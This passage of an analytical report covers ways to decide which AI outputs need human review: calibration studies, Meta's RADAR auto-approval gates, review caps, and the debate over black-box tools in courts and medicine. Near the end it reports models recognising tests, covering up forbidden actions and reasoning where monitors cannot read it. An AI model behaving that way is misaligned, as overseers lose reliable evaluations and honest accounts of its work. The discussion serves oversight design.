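Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to check so that errors remained in no more than 1 percent of elements. A firm has to set its confidence threshold before it knows where the errors are, so Ahuja chose each threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

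| Set-up | Share of output to check | Configurations that stayed within 1 percent | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and stated confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, stated confidence and self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain set-up needed more checking because the model stated no confidence. Reviewers had nothing to sort the outputs by, so the method required them to check every one. Errors don't explain the extra checking, since the plain set-up's average accuracy was 96.2 percent, slightly above the 94.8 percent of the other two. Every plain configuration stayed within the tolerance because all of its outputs were checked.

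According to the paper's abstract, only self-checking exceeded the tolerance, but in the paper's results the set-up without self-checking also exceeded it, in three of 20 configurations. The 44 percent figure for self-checking is probably too low, because even a reviewer who knew where the errors were would have had to check 47 percent of that output to stay within the tolerance. Some of the apparent reduction in checking therefore seems to come from skipping outputs that needed a check.

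A firm can guard against this by checking a random sample of the outputs it would otherwise skip. If 300 random outputs above the confidence threshold contain no errors, the error rate among the skipped outputs is probably below 1 percent.

Buyers who only see a demonstration learn little about whether a tool's confidence is useful. In Ahuja's study, 57 of the 72 configurations got everything right in one run on one case, which is roughly what a demonstration shows. Only 32 also met a stricter standard of at least 99 percent accuracy, consistent results across repeated runs, genuine citations, and stated confidence that helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

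### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each and had them state their confidence in each answer. It scored each model by the average squared gap between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that guessed randomly and always stated 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875.

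Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103, about level with the one person who took the test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, even though it was among Google's newest models. Companies have since released better models, but this result is a good reason to test a new model's calibration instead of assuming it has improved.

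A badly calibrated model may still rank its answers usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. For the 87 problems in the main analysis, it put its average chance of success at 62 percent, but it solved nine, or 10 percent. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or higher (24 percent), and five of the other 70 (7 percent).

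A mathematician with time for only 17 problems should therefore pick the ones with the highest ratings, but should not expect the model to solve three-quarters of them. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which relied on the same argument. The model made its estimates before trying the problems, so the estimates do not measure its confidence in finished answers.

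A team that reads the 50 least certain outputs each week needs confidence scores that rank the outputs well, but the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. They do have to be accurate if the team skips every output with a stated confidence above 95 percent.

Either policy can miss errors in a model's most confident answers. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing 20 percent of a model's answers to financial questions for review. Choosing them by confidence measures based on the model's output caught between 7 and 25 percent of the confident but wrong answers. A random sample would catch about 20 percent, so these measures were sometimes worse than random choice. Measures based on the model's internal activity caught 26 to 40 percent, but companies that sell access to their models often do not let customers see this activity.

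The amount of checking also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If 24 answers in 100 are wrong and the user can tolerate an error rate of 10 percent, the user would have to hold back 16 answers even with a perfect ranking, leaving eight wrong ones among 84. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share to hold back as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the tool's error rate and α is the rate the user can tolerate. Real rankings are imperfect, so more answers need checking. In tests reported in *Pinocchio* (2026), reviewers guided by an uncertainty score would have had to check 78 or 79 percent of answers to reach 95 percent accuracy.

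A threshold that works for one kind of work may fail for another. Kotte applied thresholds chosen on one dataset to another. In 16 cases, the model's overall error rate on the new dataset exceeded the target, and in 14 of those, the error rate among accepted answers did too. A firm therefore has to retest its threshold when the work or the model changes.

### Risk scores

A tool's confidence does not measure how much harm an error would do. By the cost formula given earlier, reviewers should usually check a change with a 2 percent chance of causing a $50,000 loss before one with a 20 percent chance of a $500 loss, because the average loss is $1,000 for the first and $100 for the second.

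Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also take into account how easily a reviewer could correct the error and how long the review would take. They rank answers by

chance of error × ease of correction × impact ÷ cost of review

A test of this approach used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough review time to check 144. Ranking answers only by their chance of error selected 144 that were almost all wrong, but only about 43 of them could be corrected from the available evidence. Ranking by the full formula selected about 102 that could be corrected.

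The formula also left more of the serious errors unread, because wrong conclusions were harder to correct than wrong numbers. In one run broken down by type of error, it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. This could be a bad tradeoff when the stakes are high. A reviewer who cannot correct an answer can still stop anyone from using it, but the test's main measure did not count this as a benefit.

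Software companies can estimate risk from records of past incidents. Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a code change is to cause a serious fault for users. The first version described in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) used simple facts, such as how many files a change touched and how well its author knew them. In tests on past data, the 5 percent of changes it ranked riskiest accounted for 18.7 percent of severe incidents, the top 10 percent for 27.9 percent, and the top half for 84.6 percent. A language model trained on Meta's code changes raised these figures to about 26, 42 and 89 percent. Meta (2025) says the score has helped it eliminate major code freezes, periods when developers could not release changes.

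At Amazon's Prime Video, about 5 percent of changes cause incidents. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which ones. In a set of 2,980 changes, it flagged 79 percent of those that caused incidents, and 93 percent of its warnings were correct. An engineer who followed the warnings would read about 127 changes. About 32 (1.1 percent) of the other 2,853 would still cause incidents. Code complexity predicted risk much better than the number of lines changed, so a short change to complicated code may need review more than a long change to simple code.

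### How Meta's RADAR approves changes

Meta uses its risk score both to get extra reviewers for dangerous changes and to let safe ones skip human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, the system that handles the safe ones. Take a change in which an AI system deletes a function that no other code uses. To join the shared code without human review, it has to pass these gates:

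1. RADAR identifies where the change came from. Meta's AI coding tool works from "runbooks", each of which contains instructions for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, people rarely rejected or reverted them, and there were enough of them to judge. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks and limits how many changes each can make per day.
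2. The change must not touch open-source code, code covered by financial reporting rules, or code that requires additional review.
3. The change must have a low enough risk score. For a trusted runbook, it must be among the safest 50 percent of changes. The usual limit for other AI sources is the safest 20 percent.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must put every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security problem sends the change to a person.
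5. The approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

Automated tests also run on the changes, and Meta can pause a source that causes an incident. If a script makes a fixed, mechanical change without AI, Meta can approve the script once and skip the AI review of each change. Changes written by people normally have to be among the safest 5 percent, and people still review some of them after release.

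RADAR's limit is therefore much looser for trusted AI runbooks than for people. Developers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were more lenient towards people. If a low-risk cleanup had passed its tests, 86 percent would accept it without further explanation from a person, but only 74 percent from an AI system. Meta's choice still makes sense, because a runbook builds up a record by doing one narrow job many times, while a person's next change could be almost anything.

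### What RADAR's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them into the shared code. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often.

RADAR received the low-risk changes, so these figures do not show that automated review is safer than human review. Suppose a company's deletions of unused code cause one incident per 100,000 changes, while its changes to live features cause one per 2,000. A system that approved every deletion without reading it would have one-fiftieth the incident rate of the live-feature changes.

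Meta's earlier data suggest that selection has a large effect. In the study by Abreu and colleagues, the safer half of changes accounted for 15.4 percent of severe incidents, so the riskier half had about 5.5 times the incident rate. RADAR's other gates remove still more risky changes. The rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not land itself.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also report that experts examined the incidents and, it seems, judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is more direct evidence of whether human review would have helped, though the experts were judging with hindsight. Meta also relaxed RADAR's risk limit from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent, and they say this did not make the code less safe. But they report only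 a single overall incident rate, so readers cannot tell whether incidents became more common after Meta relaxed the limit.

A better test would take changes that pass every gate and send a random half to human reviewers. If both halves caused equally few incidents, human review would be adding little for such changes. Because incidents are so rare, the test would need very many changes, but RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day.

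Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, report a randomised trial at Meta that covered more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5 percent and assigned some of them an extra reviewer. Those changes got more comments and revisions, and the share whose final version was no longer high-risk rose by 9.56 percent, while review time rose by only 0.45 percent. These are good signs, but a lower risk score is weaker evidence than fewer incidents would be.

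Other software projects are adopting similar systems. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes by the project's maintainers. Anthropic's Claude Code team combines automated checks with human approval based on risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

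A small team probably has too few past incidents to train a risk-scoring model. Even Prime Video had only 149 incident-causing changes to train its model on. The team could instead use simple rules, such as requiring a person to read every change that affects payments, logins or customer data.

### Volume caps

Sorting outputs helps only if reviewers can keep up with the ones selected for review. If a team starts sending only half of its changes to human reviewers and the total number of changes then doubles, the reviewers have as many to read as when they checked every change.

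Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes limiting how much material enters review. The proposal is for institutions that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices and scientific journals. Review can be thorough only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. An institution might set its limit at 100 hours of review a week. Reviewers take submissions in order, give each one the time it needs, and carry over whatever they do not finish.

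Hiring more reviewers raises C, but this helps only briefly if the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage. If reviewers are already at full capacity and the workload grows by 30 percent a year, twice as many reviewers can keep up for only 2.6 years. If a limit on submissions cuts the growth rate to 15 percent, they can keep up for about five years.

Some institutions already restrict how much people can submit. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim (a statement of what the patent would protect) after the fifteenth. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims per application in 2007 but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

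A cap on review time protects the quality of review but lengthens the wait. If submissions that need 150 hours of review arrive each week and reviewers can spend only 100, the backlog grows by 50 hours a week. After a year, a new submission would wait 26 weeks. To prevent this, the institution would have to turn away a third of the work. If it did so without considering content, it would turn away good submissions along with bad ones.

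People can also get around a cap on the number of submissions by making each one longer. After the European Patent Office introduced claim fees, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Naito therefore suggests scoring submissions on several easily counted features, such as pages, claims and references. For each extra submission, people over the limit would have to spend time waiting, with their identity verified. But rich applicants could pay others to wait, and waiting would be harder for people with disabilities or long journeys. Naito offers waiting only as proof that such a system is possible and does not recommend it as it stands. Caps are also harder to justify in court cases, because access to a court is a right.

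In Naito's simulations, combining a submission limit with the score delays overload by a median of three years compared with only expanding review capacity. The simulations rely on assumed values, and the advantage disappears in most runs if people learn to get around the score within about six years. Even with both measures, half of the demand exceeds capacity by the tenth year in the median run.

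A cap is easier to operate inside a company, because the company controls both the writing and the reviewing. With 30 hours a week and 35 minutes per change, the team of ten could carefully review about 51 changes, half of its current 102. Its developers would have to decide which changes were worth making before asking an AI system to write them. The loss might be smaller than it sounds, since Chen and Stratton found that pull requests rose much more than resolved issues when firms adopted agents.

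## Arguments for and against restricting tools that cannot be checked

Random samples, confidence ratings, risk scores and caps help a team decide which outputs to check, but they are useful only if a reviewer can tell whether an output is wrong. When nobody can do that in time and at an affordable cost, the people responsible must choose between using the tool anyway and restricting it, which means banning it for a particular use or allowing it only under certain conditions.

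Before chatbots existed, people argued about restricting tools that cannot be checked, mostly over software that scores people. One such tool, COMPAS, estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. A judge cannot check the estimate before acting on it. It may take years to learn whether a released defendant is arrested again, and nobody can learn what a detained defendant would have done if released.

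Most of the debate about restricting these tools is about opacity, so its arguments apply only partly to tools that nobody can check. Critics call such tools black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses the term for models that are either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. A black box's output can still be checkable, for example if the tool only finds the prime factors of a number. Understanding how a tool works also doesn't always make its output checkable. Rudin thinks that COMPAS, which estimates defendants' risk of reoffending, would be easy to understand if its maker published it, but a judge who understood it perfectly would still not know whether a particular defendant will be arrested again.

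### Reasons that people can contest

In October 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, called for an end to black-box systems in core public institutions. *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies* covers criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, and applies both to systems that agencies build and to those they license from vendors. The institute's main reason was due process, the principle that officials must follow fair procedures and let people answer the case against them. At a minimum, it wanted the public to be able to audit, test and review such systems.

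The institute cites teachers in Texas who successfully sued their school district for evaluating them with an opaque and deeply flawed algorithm. Suppose an algorithm rates a teacher as ineffective because someone has entered another class's results under the teacher's name. The teacher has nothing to dispute with only the score, but could find the mistake in minutes if the district also provided the list of pupils. The algorithm's overall accuracy doesn't help this teacher, even if it rates 95 percent of the others correctly. Giving reasons lets teachers check their own ratings, at no cost to the district, using facts that its reviewers don't know.

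Defenders of opaque tools argue that human decisions are no easier to inspect. For example, a head teacher who dislikes someone can give a respectable reason for a bad rating. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) cites an argument by Zerilli and others that medical AI should not have to be more transparent than human decision-makers.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Kate Crawford, who cofounded AI Now, asks only that people have equivalent due-process protection against algorithmic and human decisions. She adds in *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government* that an agency can sometimes disclose how well a system performs without disclosing its code. Performance figures would help the teachers' union argue against using the algorithm at all, but not help the teacher with the wrong class list.

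Part of this disagreement is about values, which experiments can't settle. Someone may believe that the state owes people reasons even if the reasons never change an outcome. But researchers could test whether reasons help people correct mistakes. They could give volunteers mock decisions with planted errors and compare three groups: one that gets only a score, one that also gets the data behind it, and one that can ask for a fresh decision by a person. If fresh decisions corrected as many errors as access to the data did, an agency could keep an opaque tool and offer easy appeals.

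### Whether opacity buys accuracy

Many people assume that a model has to be complicated to be accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for structured data such as ages, dates and counts of past offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
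- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

Simple models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, independently of each other, 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries.

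A model that people can read may end up more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other. Reading the models' results led to larger gains because it exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

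Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Rudin warns that the stronger rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from building useful systems.

Critics usually reply that many tasks do not involve structured data. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues accept Rudin's point for predictions from a few patient records, but expect simpler models to be less accurate on medical images and genetic sequences. Rudin thinks developers can make some image models more interpretable without making them less accurate. But a short list of rules cannot draft a legal brief, so Rudin's argument has little force against most uses of language models.

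An agency could have a language model decide each welfare claim, but staff would then have to check every decision. Alternatively, the model could write an ordinary program that applies the welfare rules, and staff could read and test that program once. This works only for claims that the rules fully settle, but many claims may be of that kind.

This dispute is easier to settle than most because anyone with the data can build an interpretable model and a black-box model and compare them. If the interpretable model is slightly less accurate, someone still has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up. Babic and colleagues would give up some accuracy when a hospital allocates scarce dialysis machines, because fairness there requires clear rules set in advance, but not when a tool diagnoses irregular heartbeats, because they consider accuracy more important than understanding in that case.

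### Human oversight as a cover

Many institutions allow a tool they do not fully trust if a person makes the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that this condition does little to prevent harm and makes flawed tools look acceptable. Reviewers miss many errors, as the experiments described earlier found, and also overrule correct advice. Green cites a study of police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people.

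Green's main example of false legitimacy is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing if they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so courts have no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any.

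Oversight can also shift blame for a tool's errors onto the people overseeing it. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use it.

Green would let an agency use an algorithm only after the agency showed, with evidence, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it, and the public then approved the agency's report. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, because greater accuracy would not make them just. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, public tests.

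| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with some supervision | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

People who oversee a tool badly may decide even worse without it, which weakens the case for a ban based on this evidence. Suppose that people working alone get 80 of 100 decisions right, the tool alone gets 90 right, and people using the tool get 86 right. The overseers do worse than the tool alone, but banning it would still mean six fewer correct decisions in every hundred. Oversight also sometimes works. Green cites an evaluation of a family screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode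 many of the algorithm's errors.

Only an experiment that measures all three arrangements can show which is best for a given decision. Green proposes that developers and agencies run such experiments before adopting a tool, first with laypeople and then with the professionals who will use it. Results from one task may not apply to another, so a single successful trial would not justify human oversight as a general safeguard.

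### Who bears the errors

The people who save money by not checking a tool often do not suffer from its mistakes. Rudin gives the example of a prisoner who serves extra years because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality estimates from a private company's model. The model rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerously bad and people's cars were covered in ash.

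Public agencies can therefore have the same reason to skip checks as the firms in the model by Catalini and colleagues. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to decide 100,000 benefit claims a year, and the system wrongly denies 1 percent of them. Each wrong denial costs the claimant $6,000. A check costs $20 per claim and catches 70 percent of the mistakes. Checking every claim would cost the agency $2 million and save claimants $4.2 million, but only the $2 million would appear in the agency's budget.

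Opponents of restriction would rather make the agency pay for its mistakes. If it had to compensate every wrongly denied claimant in full, checking would save it $4.2 million, so it would check without a ban. Catalini and colleagues also propose insurance against AI failures and public spending on the means of checking AI systems.

Liability fails, however, if victims do not seek compensation. Green notes that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a human review. If only one wrongly denied claimant in ten seeks compensation, checking saves the agency just $420,000, so it will again prefer not to check. Compensation would have to be nearly five times the actual loss to change that. Some victims cannot seek compensation at all, such as a patient who never learns that an operation was unnecessary. Liability is therefore weakest where errors are hardest to detect, so the case for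 restriction is stronger for tools that nobody can check.

A restriction can also harm third parties. If the AI system decides a claim in a day and staff take two months, a ban makes everyone wait, and staff will wrongly deny some claims too. An audit of a few hundred random denials would help to settle which harm is greater by measuring how many are wrong and how many of the wrongly denied claimants had noticed.

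### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Opponents of a ban on black-box tools often cite such cases, because tests of a treatment's results can justify using it even when nobody can explain how it works.

A good explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. On this view, regulators should test an AI system as they test a drug, approve it only for the uses in which tests show it works, and keep monitoring it. Babic and colleagues add that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and trust a drug because a regulator has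 approved it and other experts have examined it.

Durán and Jongsma turn this into a general theory they call computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a system's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does: comparison with known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result depends on quirks of the model, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement. They doubt that transparency alone can show this, because if a second program explains the first, someone has to establish that the second program is right.

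Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable result settles what a doctor should do. If a system accurately predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and want to be safe, so choosing between these options requires further deliberation.

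In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that such value judgements can be hidden inside the system. If it recommends chemotherapy, the patient may be unable to find out whether the recommendation favours a longer life over less pain. They also question the comparison with drugs, because aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data.

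An accurate system can also be dangerous if people use it for a different task. AI Now mentions a system for pneumonia patients that missed a major risk factor. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia, which was true because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Its predictions were accurate under existing care, but a hospital that used them to choose whom to send home might have killed people with asthma.

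Critics of black boxes cite this case to demand models that doctors can read. Their opponents reply that the hospital should have tested the system on the decision it would inform. A trial of admissions could have revealed the problem, but at some risk to its patients, while someone reading a simple model could have spotted it without risk to anyone. Interpretability is therefore most useful before the first trial, when nobody knows which mistakes to look for.

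In a review of this medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. This compromise relies on a doctor to supervise the system, so its safety depends on how well the doctor can catch the system's mistakes.

### The cost of withholding a better tool

The alternative to an opaque tool is often a person whose judgement is also opaque. Experienced doctors cannot fully describe how they weigh a patient's age, history and symptoms. A tool's accuracy is easier to measure than a doctor's, since researchers can run the tool on thousands of old cases with known outcomes.

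Banning a tool does harm if it makes fewer mistakes than the people who would do the work instead. Suppose 100,000 people a year attend cancer screening and 600 of them have cancer. If doctors find 80 percent of the cancers and the tool finds 90 percent, a ban leads to 60 more missed cancers a year. These patients will probably never know that a better test existed, so they are as easy to overlook as patients harmed by an unnecessary operation.

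This argument assumes that the tool is better in ordinary use. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI medical devices, usually without clinical trials, because they resembled devices already on sale. They want more trials in which higher-risk devices are used by the people they are meant for. A regulator could at first allow a promising tool only within such trials. This would still delay its benefits, but it would produce the evidence needed to allow wider use.

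A single tool may also make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, so a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same wrong answer.

Naito argues that nominal oversight is not acceptable just because AI makes fewer mistakes than people, since the total number of failures matters more than the rate where mistakes can be catastrophic. If an AI system cuts the error rate from 2 to 1 percent but raises the number of decisions from 10,000 to 30,000, errors rise from 200 to 300. This objection is strong if the extra decisions have little value, as with large numbers of weak patent applications, but weak if they are diagnoses for people who would otherwise have seen no doctor, because the additional correct diagnoses may save far more people than the additional errors harm.

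### Bans and hidden use

Opponents also argue that a ban makes people hide their use of AI. An employee under pressure can paste a confidential report into a chatbot on a private phone. The employer then has no record of what the AI wrote and no reason to check it more carefully than other work. Naito similarly argues that if rules require people to disclose their use of AI but nobody can verify the disclosures, reviewers still have to treat every submission as possibly AI-generated.

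A public agency would find a ban much harder to evade than an individual employee using a chatbot would. A court system, for example, has to buy a risk score, install it and train staff to use it. The objection that bans will be evaded is therefore weak against AI Now's proposal, which concerned public agencies, and much stronger against a firm's ban on AI-drafted memos.

An employer could estimate a ban's effect on use with anonymous surveys before and after it. If use falls by 80 percent, the remaining hidden use may be acceptable. If it falls by only 10 percent, the ban's main effect has been that the employer no longer has records of that use.

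### When average performance can replace checking

Both sides agree that testing matters, but they disagree about whether a good average test result can replace checking each output. Under the cost formula given earlier, it can if the result shows that checking each output would cost more than the errors prevented by checking.

Suppose an AI system that reads addresses for a parcel company misreads 0.5 percent of them, and each mistake costs $8. The average loss is four cents per parcel. If having a person confirm an address costs ten cents, checking every address would cost more than it saved, even if the person caught every mistake. The company can rely on the average because the task hardly changes, parcels with misread addresses come back within days, and nobody loses much from any one mistake.

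Average accuracy becomes a poor guide when conditions change without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that diagnoses cancer in an area with a toxic factory. When a scan is unclear and the patient lives near the factory, the system correctly classifies the cancer as serious. The factory then closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system keeps classifying these cases the same way. If 2 percent of patients live nearby and the system now overstates the disease in a quarter of them, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

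Ordinary feedback may not expose overtreatment, because a patient who has a harmless tumour removed usually recovers, which looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial can reveal it. But a trial from before the factory closed would not have revealed it, so the hospital would have to repeat the trial.

A tool can also become less accurate when it moves to another hospital. Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which refers to the type of machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word could help the network predict disease without examining the lungs. The network might look excellent in tests at one hospital but get much worse results at another that labels its images differently.

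Rare catastrophes are another exception. A test of ordinary size will almost certainly contain none, so a tool that could cause one may score better on it than a safer tool that makes more small mistakes. To rely on the average score, people would need an enormous number of tests or another good reason to think a disaster will not happen, such as a formal proof or a physical safeguard.

If people have a right to reasons for a decision, a tool's average accuracy also does not provide them. When a hospital refuses someone a dialysis machine, showing that its system is right 95 percent of the time does not explain the refusal, because the person wants to know whether this decision is one of the 5 percent that are wrong.

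Finally, a test may not measure how a system behaves in use. Some AI models can recognise that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses Anthropic's work on the problem in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model behaves better during tests, running more of them does not help, because even three thousand clean tests would show only that it rarely fails when tested.

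One remedy is to check a random sample of the system's real work. If the system cannot tell which outputs will be checked, it cannot behave differently on them. Sampling works well for frequent errors that a checker can recognise, but badly for very rare errors or when the system hides what it did. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

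### Can explanations solve the problem?

An accurate explanation of how a tool reached its output could give people reasons and help them catch mistakes, without making the tool less accurate. Most methods for explaining a black box instead train a second, simpler model to imitate its outputs, then present that model as the explanation.

Rudin argues that a simple model built to explain a black box must sometimes be wrong, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the simple model agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, it gives a false account of one case in ten. Even when the two agree, they may use different information. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race, because age and criminal record are correlated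 with race and could produce the same pattern.

Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model, but they don't show how the model used those parts. Rudin gives the example of a dog picture whose heat map looks almost the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison in which tools that used heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays.

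Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because users believe they understand the system better than they do. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that an inaccurate account of a decision can mislead people investigating a mistake. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. Neither group thinks this rules out black boxes in medicine, and both would rather rely on thorough testing. The failure of explanations therefore supports a ban only for someone who already thinks explanations are necessary.

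*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes the other side, arguing that even an approximate explanation can help doctors predict how a system will behave, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. These benefits are possible, but higher trust among doctors would not be evidence of them. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that explanations can raise doctors' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. An explanation is useful if it leads doctors to accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in the AI's advice, and the results will probably vary with the task and the kind of explanation.

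Language models can explain their outputs, but somebody has to check the explanations too. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to spot problems. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, warns that this written reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

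Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey's team used to aim for a full explanation of how neural networks work, but in December 2026 it announced that it now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text to help monitor its models, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind in 2025. For now, such tools may help a company notice that a model is misbehaving, but they cannot give a court or a patient a dependable explanation of a particular decision.

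Some decisions can be justified without an account of how the AI system reached them. Suppose an agency rejects a benefit claim because the claimant's monthly income is $2,400 and the limit is $2,100. The claimant can check both figures and reply that the income was really $1,900. If the law makes income above the limit a sufficient reason for rejection, it does not matter whether the system relied on that reason. An agency can therefore use an opaque system and still give adequate reasons when fixed rules decide the case, as long as the system's output has to include the rule and the facts. A prediction that someone will be arrested within two years cannot be justified this way, because no fact in the file proves it right or wrong.

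## Rules that already restrict tools or require checking

Courts, regulators and software projects already have rules for AI output that is hard to check. Few ban it outright. Most allow it only if somebody checks the output, keeps records or shows that the tool works.

### Court filings

On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, approved a rule on filings prepared with AI. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. No other federal appeals court has such a rule, according to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ based partly on Reuters.

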